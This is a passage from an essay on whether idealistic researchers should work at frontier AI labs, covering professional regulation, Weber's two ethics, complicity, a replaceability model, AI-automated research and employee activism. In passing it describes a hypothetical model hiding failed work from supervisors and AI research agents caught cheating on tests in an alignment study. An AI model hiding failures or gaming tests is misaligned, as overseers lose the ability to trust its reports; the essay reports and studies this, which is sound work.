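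### How other dangerous professions manage

Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue that published both papers, would rather not debate grand visions. She told Hendrix that engineers should go back to applying AI to particular problems, such as diagnosing a disease, because a tool with one purpose is much easier to understand and control. She doesn't think society needs better visionaries or an end to technology, and she pointed out that governments license and regulate cars.

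Other dangerous professions show what this might involve. In civil engineering, a licensed engineer signs the plans and can lose her licence if they are unsafe. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The engineers had approved a change to the supports without redoing the calculations, and Missouri revoked the licences of the two responsible. An engineer who knows this has a selfish reason to check her plans. She can also refuse a client's unsafe request more easily, because the next licensed engineer the client asks will have the same duty.

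Aviation does more to make honesty cheap. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and if they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty. The regulator learns about near misses it would never otherwise hear of, and it doesn't need heroic pilots. Few AI researchers have either a licence to lose or a comparable place to confess. (Laws that protect whistleblowers cover a related but different problem.)

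Medicine offers the most encouraging case. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She found the safety evidence too thin and kept asking for more, despite the company's repeated pressure. By the time the company withdrew its application, doctors had linked the drug to severe malformations in thousands of babies. Kelsey had a strong character, but the law also let her refuse, and her employer earned nothing from the drug's sales. A safety researcher at a frontier lab may be just as stubborn but have neither advantage.

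Outside inspection works badly when the inspectors aren't really outside. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Ahmed's worry about insularity matters here as well. Suppose a lab's reviewers wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models, and outside inspectors also miss 20%. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous model gets past both only 4% of the time:

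0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

But suppose half of the models that fool the lab also fool the inspectors for the same reason, because everyone learned the same tests from the same people. If the inspectors miss 20% of the rest, the figure triples:

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%

An inspector who shares the builders' ideals may be pleasant to deal with, but one who thinks differently is often more useful.

Like the comparison with bridges, these comparisons are limited because nobody can yet calculate whether a superintelligence is safe. A law can require a lab to run tests and show the results to outsiders, but it can't make the tests good enough. Idealists face the same problem, since a researcher can't use her conscience to detect whether a model is deceiving her.

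Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) warn in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* against simply transferring old rules to a new technology. They see institutions as an important source of stability but think they need serious reform, and they criticise people who treat existing professions and regulations as fixed. Their example is clinical trials, which will slow down any cures that AI discovers. They would also ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

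Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad set of defences, with society's resilience at the centre and aligning the models as only one part. They don't discuss researchers' motives, but their position implies that if hospitals, banks and power grids can survive an AI system that misbehaves, less depends on whether the person who trained it was virtuous. Resilience should help a great deal with a cyberattack or a faulty medical tool. It would help much less against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears, so people who share his view will think Kapoor and colleagues are preparing for the wrong disaster.

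### Weber's two ethics

The German sociologist Max Weber distrusted idealists in power for a different reason. He gave the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) to students in Munich during a revolution, when many young people hoped to remake the country through purity of purpose. He described two ways people can judge their political acts. Under an ethic of conviction, a person does what is right, leaves the results to God, and blames the world or other people's stupidity if things turn out badly. Under an ethic of responsibility, a person answers for the foreseeable results of her actions and must allow for other people's ordinary failings.

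A hypothetical researcher must approve a model before her lab can ship it. Her tests show that the model sometimes hides failed work from the people supervising it. The launch is on Thursday, and a rival plans to release something similar next week. Under an ethic of conviction, she refuses to vouch for a system she thinks is unsafe, whatever the rival does. Under an ethic of responsibility, she has to consider what each choice would lead to, including whether two more weeks would produce a fix, whether the lab could release the model to a few customers and watch it closely, and whether those customers would be careful or would give it their passwords. She might still refuse, or she might approve a limited release. If she approves it and people are hurt, her good intentions don't excuse her.

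The race argument's focus on consequences does not by itself make it an ethic of responsibility. Weber noticed that people of conviction often make a similar calculation to justify one last terrible effort. During the First World War, he said, some revolutionary socialists would have chosen several more years of war followed by a revolution over immediate peace without one. A lab that accepts a serious risk of catastrophe today because it expects its own victory to make the world safe reasons in much the same way. Weber would judge such a lab by whether it is honest about the likely results, including the chance that it speeds up the race and then loses.

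Weber didn't think either ethic was enough alone. He admired the mature person who feels the weight of the consequences and still, at some point, says "Here I stand, I can do no other." He also thought that a good official carries out an order she disagrees with as conscientiously as if she agreed, while a political leader takes personal responsibility for what he does. A lab researcher fits neither role well, because she takes instructions as an official does, but from people the public can't vote out.

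### What moral conviction does to people

Psychologists have tested some of what Weber suspected. Linda Skitka, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, measures moral conviction by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale. She and her colleagues separately measure how extreme, important and certain the position is. Someone can be quite certain about a tax rule, for example, without seeing it as a question of right and wrong.

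Some of the findings support people who want idealists in the labs. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka put students who opposed torture into what seemed to be an online discussion with peers who supported it, though the researchers had made up the peers' answers. Students with stronger moral convictions gave way less, even after controlling for the general strength of their attitudes. Conviction also weakens deference to authority. For *Limits on Legitimacy* (2009), Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Lytle surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 700 American adults about a Supreme Court case on physician-assisted suicide. Those with stronger moral convictions on the issue trusted the Court less to decide it and were readier to reject a ruling they disagreed with. A lab would want some of this independence in a researcher whose managers and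 colleagues all want to launch soon.

The same independence has drawbacks. *Moral Conviction* (2005), by Skitka, Bauman and Edward Sargis, reports four studies. In the first two, people with stronger moral convictions wanted more social distance from those who disagreed with them, even when the other person was only the owner of a shop they might use. In the third, participants sat farther from someone they believed disagreed with them about abortion. In the fourth, which is the most relevant to a lab, small groups were asked to agree on a procedure for settling a controversial issue, an easier task than settling the issue itself. Groups that disagreed about a moral issue showed less goodwill and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure than groups that disagreed about a non-moral one.

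Moral conviction can also make people care less about whether a procedure is fair. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen (2002) surveyed people about Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami wanted to keep him in the United States after his mother drowned on the way there. They did so before federal agents seized him from the relatives' house, after the raid, and after his return to Cuba. People with strong moral convictions about where he belonged tended to judge the decision fair if it produced the outcome they wanted, and that preference predicted their later judgments much better than their earlier views of the procedure did.

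These findings probably apply only partly to research teams. Most of the participants were reacting to strangers or distant authorities over abortion, torture or assisted suicide. Researchers in the same lab know one another, share a task and can often settle an argument by running another test. The studies also mostly measured convictions that people already had, so something else about those people may explain part of the effect. Sitting farther from a stranger is also very different from ignoring a colleague's warning about a model.

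But researchers at frontier labs disagree about whether a release could help kill everyone, which is at least as moral a question as assisted suicide. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, nobody contested the founding goal of making AGI benefit humanity, but the leadership was split over how to reach it, according to Big Think's account of Hao's book. One episode proves little, and this one also involved money and personal power, but it suggests that hiring people who all believe in the mission won't ensure that they can settle a serious disagreement.

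Skitka's work may also offer a partial remedy. A person's moral conviction varies from issue to issue, and it can be about a procedure. Many doctors, for example, feel strongly that a patient must consent to treatment. If researchers felt the same way about letting outsiders examine a dangerous model before its release, their conviction would protect that procedure. Whether a lab could deliberately create such a norm is unknown.

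### Until the rules catch up

Defenders of idealism can accept this argument in theory and reply that the rules aren't ready. Hao told Big Think that governments should regulate AI but that the politics of the time made this unlikely. Researchers have to make decisions before any regulations arrive, and this lag is the best reason to care about their motives now. Rules also need decent people to apply them. Another reviewer in Kelsey's job might have approved thalidomide under the same law.

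But this reply doesn't justify giving idealists a free hand until there are laws. Labs influence how long that takes, since they lobby over the bills. A company that appeals to its staff's good character while weakening those bills is prolonging the lack of regulation it uses as an excuse. Labs can also adopt many of the older professions' habits without waiting for a law. They could name the person who answers for each release, protect staff who report their own mistakes, and give an outsider the power to delay a launch. These measures don't require exceptional people, although getting a company to agree to them would probably take unusually stubborn ones, and money might affect their judgement too.

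## Does one researcher's choice change the outcome?

Yoshua Bengio asks researchers to leave the frontier labs, and 80,000 Hours encourages some people to join them. Both assume that one person's decision makes a difference. People at a lab with thousands of staff often doubt this, either because one contribution seems too small to matter or because somebody else would make it anyway. Philosophers have mostly rejected the first reason but have found the second much harder to answer.

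### A chemist and a keener rival

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a man called George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would go to a rival with no scruples, who would probably move the research along faster.

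A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt that this was right. He argued that people live by projects and commitments that they can't treat as just more preferences to add up. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, gives the example of a father committed to caring for his own son, not for children in general. Williams thought George would lose his integrity if he had to abandon his opposition to weapons whenever someone worse would otherwise do the work, because what he did with his life would then depend on other people's bad intentions.

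A researcher who thinks it is wrong to build superintelligence can refuse a lab job for that reason, even if she is certain that a more eager candidate will take it. But her refusal may leave other people worse off, and Williams accepted that the stakes can matter more than integrity. In his companion story, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should. A researcher who believes that her presence at a lab would save many lives is in a position more like Jim's, although she doesn't know exactly what will happen if she refuses, as Jim does.

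The utilitarian advice also has a practical problem. George does good mainly by doing the job worse than his rival would, but an AI lab would probably notice a researcher who worked slowly on purpose and replace her.

### Small shares of a large harm

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed the same excuse, "someone else will", in an essay called "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He observed that most of us don't take this excuse very seriously, but that it is very hard to refute if only consequences count. He distinguished it from the excuse that one act is too small to matter.

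To test the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. In the first week, each bandit eats one villager's plate of a hundred beans. In the second, each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, though the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

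Glover answered that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Suppose a lab with 5,000 staff adds 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Among 8 billion people, that is 160 million expected deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the added chance of extinction). If everyone at the lab contributed equally, each employee's share would be 32,000 expected deaths, so being one of thousands is no excuse when the total is this large.

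Dividing up the harm doesn't work as well when it arrives all at once. One more vote for a candidate who loses by thousands changes nothing, and one more engineer may not change when a lab finishes a model. Kagan (2011) argued that such cases usually involve a small chance of a large effect. A butcher might order another crate of 25 chickens only after selling 25, so most customers change nothing, but each has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering the order. Similarly, an engineer with a 1% chance of getting a model finished 100 days sooner speeds it up by one day on average.

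In Derek Parfit's best-known example, as the New Statesman (2025) retold it, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No single press makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit thought that the torturers act wrongly. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed, but called his three main arguments for this "highly questionable". If Parfit is right, a lab researcher can't defend her work by pointing out that nobody would notice her part in it.

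The question is harder if someone else would do the researcher's work in her place. If two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman changed the outcome. Parfit originally held that each acts wrongly because they kill him together. On this view, a researcher could share in a wrong even if her absence would have changed nothing. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, traces the view mainly to intuitions about such cases. But in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, Parfit gave up the appeal to what people do together and wrote that "the mistake was mine". A researcher who cares only about consequences therefore can't rely on Parfit to avoid estimating her own effect. Someone who cares about complicity can still say that both gunmen are murderers, as most courts would.

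People can also abuse the excuse, even though it is sometimes sound. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describes Glover's discussion of whether those who understand the argument should keep it secret, since others would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Lab employees can hardly avoid hearing the argument.

### Degrees of complicity

Complicity comes in degrees, so a researcher can ask how much of it a job involves. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, offer the most detailed way to judge this in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They think a person is complicit if she knowingly contributes to someone else's wrong, even if she doesn't want it to succeed. Her blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares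 the wrongdoers' purpose. Contributions also differ in how close they are to the harm, how reversible they are, and how often she makes them.

Someone who trains new models all day is close to the danger and contributes to it often. A person who tests those models is further away, and an accountant is further still. A person's contribution may be smaller if somebody else would have done the same work, but it isn't zero.

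Knowledge matters too. Awkwardly, a researcher who believes her work could kill everyone seems more complicit than a colleague who sincerely thinks the danger is science fiction. Neither wants anyone to die, but both may want their lab to win the race, which is closer to the wrong that critics accuse them of. All this assumes that building advanced AI is wrong, which many researchers deny.

Complicity also doesn't settle whether someone should take part. Reagle points out in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* that their framework includes people who contribute to a wrong without deserving blame. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed and treated refugees in camps that the killers largely controlled. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left. The agencies that stayed probably strengthened the killers, but they also kept sick people alive, and it is far from obvious that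 they were wrong to stay. A safety researcher who improves a reckless lab's reputation might defend herself the same way, if her research does enough good.

### A simple model of one hire

Whether it does enough good depends on her own effect on the risk, which a simple model can express:

change in risk = P × (h × t − s)

P is the baseline risk of catastrophe, s is the share of that risk that her safety work removes, and t is the number of days by which she speeds up AI progress. Both s and t are measured relative to what her replacement would do. Each day of speedup raises the risk by a proportion h, because everyone has less time to make AI safe. If her replacement would do the same work, s and t are both zero and her choice does not change the outcome.

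Suppose P is 10%, s is 0.0005 and h is 0.0002. (All three numbers are invented.) If she speeds up progress by two days, the result is:

10% × (0.0002 × 2 − 0.0005) = −0.001 percentage points

If she speeds it up by three days, it is:

10% × (0.0002 × 3 − 0.0005) = +0.001 percentage points

Her decision is good if the figure is two days and bad if it is three. In either case the effect is a thousandth of a percentage point, which among 8 billion people means 80,000 expected deaths prevented or caused.

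She breaks even at s divided by h, or 2.5 days. As in the calculation about whether a careful lab should join the race, the overall level of danger doesn't affect which choice is better, only how much is at stake. The other inputs matter a great deal:

| Inputs | Break-even speed-up | Change in risk if she speeds progress by two days | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 days | −0.001 points | 80,000 fewer |
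| Baseline risk is 50% | 2.5 days | −0.005 points | 400,000 fewer |
| Her safety work is half as useful | 1.25 days | +0.0015 points | 120,000 more |
| A lost day matters half as much | 5 days | −0.003 points | 240,000 fewer |
| Her safety work is no better than her replacement's | 0 days | +0.004 points | 320,000 more |

It is very hard for anyone to be justifiably confident about this. Suppose the researcher thinks t is equally likely to be anything from zero to five days. Her expected effect is then zero, but the possible results range from 400,000 expected deaths prevented to 400,000 caused, with an even chance that she makes things worse. I don't see how anybody could narrow t down to within a day, particularly as h and s are at least as uncertain. Experience won't help much either. She never sees the world in which someone else got her job, so even if humanity survives, she won't know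 whether she raised or lowered the odds.

The model also leaves out the deaths that earlier AI would prevent. In the earlier example about cures, advanced AI eventually prevented half of all deaths, so each day of acceleration would save about 75,000 lives. With the inputs above, each day also causes 160,000 expected deaths from catastrophe. The net is 85,000 deaths per day, which moves her break-even point from 2.5 days to about 4.7. The model also ignores competition between labs, and the answer would change again if her work helped a careful lab overtake a reckless one.

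She also has to consider what else she could do. With a two-day speedup, her lab job removes a net 0.0001 of the risk. If she could remove 0.0003 at a non-profit without speeding anything up, she should go there, even though the lab job also makes the world safer.

The effect of some other jobs is clearer. In this model, someone who does only capabilities research, and does it better than the next candidate would, raises the risk whatever the exact numbers. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities and barely speeds up development probably lowers it. It is hardest to tell whether people raise or lower the risk when their work makes models both safer and more useful, as a lot of safety research at the labs does.

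### How far do others fill the gap?

The model depends on the difference between a researcher and her replacement, which economists have studied in other professions. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022), Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining examined about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. After a death, the remaining workers' pay rose on average, especially in the dead person's occupation, and it rose more where few outsiders had the right skills. Their pay should not have changed if firms could immediately hire equally good replacements. When a manager or highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, presumably because they had depended on that person. So firms replace people only imperfectly, and they have more trouble replacing specialists.

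Research on scientists, which is more relevant to AI labs, suggests that losing a star can hurt their team without slowing the field. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examined 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. But a larger study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found that outsiders then published about 8% more in the dead scientists' fields, and that their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

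This distinction matters for judging how fast the whole field moves. It suggests that even an outstanding capabilities researcher may speed up AI less than her colleagues think. But the comparison with biology is loose. Famous biologists may keep newcomers out of their fields in a way that AI researchers don't, and a researcher who moves to another lab takes her skills with her.

The labs' history fits this picture fairly well. Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on the language model GPT-3 left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and the company still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. The eight researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017, the design behind nearly all modern language models, all eventually left Google, which still builds some of the strongest models. But Google didn't consider every one of them easy to replace, since it reportedly paid billions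 in 2024 for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the eight.

A safety team at OpenAI fared much worse. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's work on aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Safety projects might depend more on their leaders, but this one might also have been in trouble already, since Leike complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. He continued similar research at Anthropic, so the field lost less than OpenAI did.

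The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, once he learned that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb. The United States tested one the following July, and there is little sign that his departure delayed it. But he spent much of his life working for disarmament and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, so his choice may have mattered mainly because of what he did next.

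It is hard to say how scarce the best AI researchers are. The pay labs offer a few of them suggests employers see a large gap between the best candidate and the next. Safety researchers seem scarce in a different way. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". If so, a good safety researcher who stays away may leave a project undone, which makes her s larger.

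### When the replacement is an AI system

Until recently, these calculations always assumed that another person would take a researcher's place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff added to its codebase. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) reported a similar figure for OpenAI, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gave 75% for Google, where developers review the code.

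A share of code is a poor measure of a researcher's leverage. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company admits that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, tried to correct for this. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model implies that an eightfold increase in code multiplies their total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, to allow for longer and less useful code, though some colleagues disagree. Research also needs computing power, so a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output might speed up AI progress only about 1.8-fold.

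Evidence about overall progress is mixed. In August, METR (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of improvements to algorithms. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI research and development. By late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Public records and the October report may lag behind what happens inside a lab.

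If AI multiplies everyone's output by 2.5, the differences between a researcher and her replacement grow by the same factor. In the two-day example, t becomes five days and s becomes 0.00125, so she prevents 200,000 expected deaths where she used to prevent 80,000. But suppose AI multiplies her effect on capabilities by 2.5 and her safety work by only 1.5. Then the result is:

10% × (0.0002 × 5 − 0.00075) = +0.0025 percentage points

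She now causes 200,000 expected deaths, although neither her skill nor her motives have changed.

How well AI can do safety research therefore matters a lot. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, to fix in small language models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a way of training the model, trained it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. They shared their results on a forum.

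Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed solutions to seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair. People had up to eight hours to design a method and could not test and revise it, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and that human proposals closed 20% on average, but the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result. Still, a person whose safety work consists of raising scores on existing tests now has a very cheap replacement, and her s may be close to zero.

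The agents had nothing to work towards until people chose the problems and built the tests. Someone who notices a new kind of failure and finds a way to measure it may therefore have a larger s than before, because agents can quickly act on her discovery. She would also need to check their work, since Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of the attempts. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. That is the unequal case in the last calculation, and it seems to me more likely for now.

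People still direct most of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday by mid-August, but people set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for software that runs trained models. Influence is probably shifting from people who mainly carry out others' plans to senior researchers who choose what the agents do. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

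A departing researcher also leaves her computing power behind. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power those models used for one type of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving work to other models. This was a change in the use of chips, not staff, but a lab could respond to a resignation similarly, by giving the researcher's chips and agents to a colleague. It would have more trouble if many of the people who direct the agents left at once.

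## Can employees change what a lab does?

Losing many people at once would hurt a lab much more than losing them one at a time, so staff who act together can make a threat that a single researcher can't. Staff at AI companies have been trying to act together since 2018, with mixed results.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described what people do when a firm, party or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and try to fix things first.

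Employees have more influence when they can credibly threaten to leave for a rival, because a manager can safely ignore complaints from an engineer who will stay whatever happens. But if leaving is too easy, the people most likely to push for change may go instead. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to the roads. A lab could lose its best critics in the same way. Loyalty helps if it keeps them arguing for a while, but critics so loyal that they would never leave can't credibly threaten to do so.

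The number of employees who must threaten to quit depends on how much their demand would cost the company. Suppose, using invented figures, that each departure costs $500,000 in recruitment and lost work. If staff want the company to give up a $15 million contract, giving in would be cheaper than losing more than 30 people. If they want a delay that would cost $5 billion, more than 10,000 people would have to make a credible threat. Frontier labs may lose far more than $500,000 when a leading researcher leaves. At $50 million each, just over 100 such researchers could win the delay by threatening to quit, if managers believed them.

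Employees who stay to argue risk being heard but ignored. Hirschman drew on an account by James Thomson, a former White House official, of colleagues who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their superiors let them state their doubts in meetings and then carried on with the war. The dissenters felt they had done their duty, and each escalation gave them a new reason to stay and prevent something worse. A safety researcher whose managers always listen politely might ask whether her objections have changed any of their decisions.

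Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose actions affect everyone. An engineer who quits a lab still lives with whatever it builds, unlike a customer who can escape a bad toaster by switching brands. This gives the engineer a reason to stay longer than a customer would, and to keep criticising the lab after leaving, as Jacob Coxon did.

### What software engineers have tried

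Most people who write software have less bargaining power than AI researchers. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had faced at work, and interviewed 21 of them. The respondents volunteered, so the results can't show how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a larger survey, in which over half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

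Some engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues proposed technical fixes. One realised that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some people insurance, and suggested checking houses near the boundary by hand. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Others presented an ethical worry as a business problem. A researcher who feared that his team's face-recognition system would help surveillance persuaded his managers to build a more limited one by telling them the team was too small for the original project.

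Refusing outright occasionally worked. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not risk patients' lives for a rushed update, and management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Other people moved to another project or did deliberately bad work. Those who resigned often learned that the company had replaced them. But one contractor heard that his client had cancelled the project after he left, and another engineer thought his leaving had probably ended a project because nobody else could finish it.

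Employees' chances of getting a concern addressed depended heavily on how much of the business they were questioning. When one engineer reported an error in a safety simulation for cranes, his company investigated enthusiastically. An interviewee at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to the loans themselves, because the founders would just say, "Alright, leave, I guess." A researcher who wants a frontier lab to stop making AI more capable is in much the same position as that interviewee.

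Many people held back for financial reasons, particularly if they had families to support, or because of immigration rules. A worker on an American H-1B visa who loses a job must find another quickly or leave the country. Some feared that employers would blacklist them. Both hostile workplaces and friendly bosses made it harder to speak up. Only one interviewee mentioned trying to organise a union, and he had done it alone.

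Engineers who object also need colleagues who care about possible harms. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing an organisation that wanted its data scientists to consider the harms their systems might do. Most of the data scientists ignored the forms it had designed for this. One said she would fill them in only if she had to, and one team completed them afterwards to show clients. The researchers also gave 29 practitioners vivid stories about how their own systems could go wrong. These practitioners spent about ten times as long looking for harms as people who read ordinary stories. Vivid stories probably wouldn't help much at Anthropic, where by Coxon's account people already understand the stakes.

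### Google and the military

Google's staff won the best-known early victory. The company had agreed to help the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage, in a programme called Project Maven. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract expire the following year, and it published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

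This fits Hirschman's scheme well. Good AI engineers could easily find other jobs. Google gave up fairly little to keep its staff, since the initial contract was reportedly worth no more than about $15 million, although some executives hoped it would lead to much more. Google still finished the contract and said it would continue other military work. Other companies took over Maven, so the protest changed what Google did much more than what the Pentagon did.

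In February 2025 Google removed the pledge against weapons and surveillance that protesters had won in 2018. The pledge was company policy, so Google could rewrite it once the pressure had gone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that the world was competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The staff were in a weaker position by then. In April 2024 Google had fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that it shares with Amazon. The next month about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter against military contracts, without much visible effect.

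In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own leaders to insist on the same limits. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon almost immediately. After criticism from staff and the public, Altman had wording against domestic surveillance added to the deal. The concession was real but small, since OpenAI kept the contract. Anthropic gave up more by refusing, and Amodei later listed the clash among the sacrifices that Mowshowitz discusses, but Anthropic's staff were supporting a position their leaders had already taken.

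### OpenAI's staff and the board

OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to leave can be. The company's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors bring him back and resign. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, if the directors refused. Altman returned within a week, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

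The employees' threat to leave was highly credible because they could go together, keep doing the same work and lose little pay, while OpenAI would have been left with hardly anyone to run it. But they also had powerful allies in Microsoft and other investors, who wanted Altman back. Many employees had a financial interest as well, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and its collapse would have ended the sale. Some surely signed out of loyalty to Altman or to their colleagues, and the number of signatures doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

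This episode should worry anyone who hopes that staff will restrain the labs. OpenAI's founders had put a non-profit board in charge so that somebody could overrule the business. Whether or not the board's decision was a good one, the staff used their power to defeat the board.

OpenAI's safety researchers had much less success getting resources from the company. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". Even if OpenAI had kept that promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. If total computing power tripled each year, for example, 20% of the original amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two.

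In 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised share. When Leike resigned that May, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Sutskever were among the field's most respected researchers, so they could threaten to leave. But the team needed chips every week, and they couldn't threaten to resign each time it competed with the product teams for them. Their departure embarrassed OpenAI, but the company dissolved the team, so their colleagues didn't get the computing power.

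### The right to warn

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They argued that the labs knew more than anyone else about the dangers of their systems but had few obligations to share what they knew. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried the signatories was legal.

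In June 2024, the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments: to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI had already started to release former staff from non-disparagement agreements the month before, after a public outcry, and said it had an anonymous hotline. The signatories made no threats, and several had already left their companies. Their advantage was that their requests were easy to grant and awkward to oppose in public, and legislators could require the commitments if the companies refused.

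California protects some AI whistleblowers under a law known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to show that the company has broken a law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

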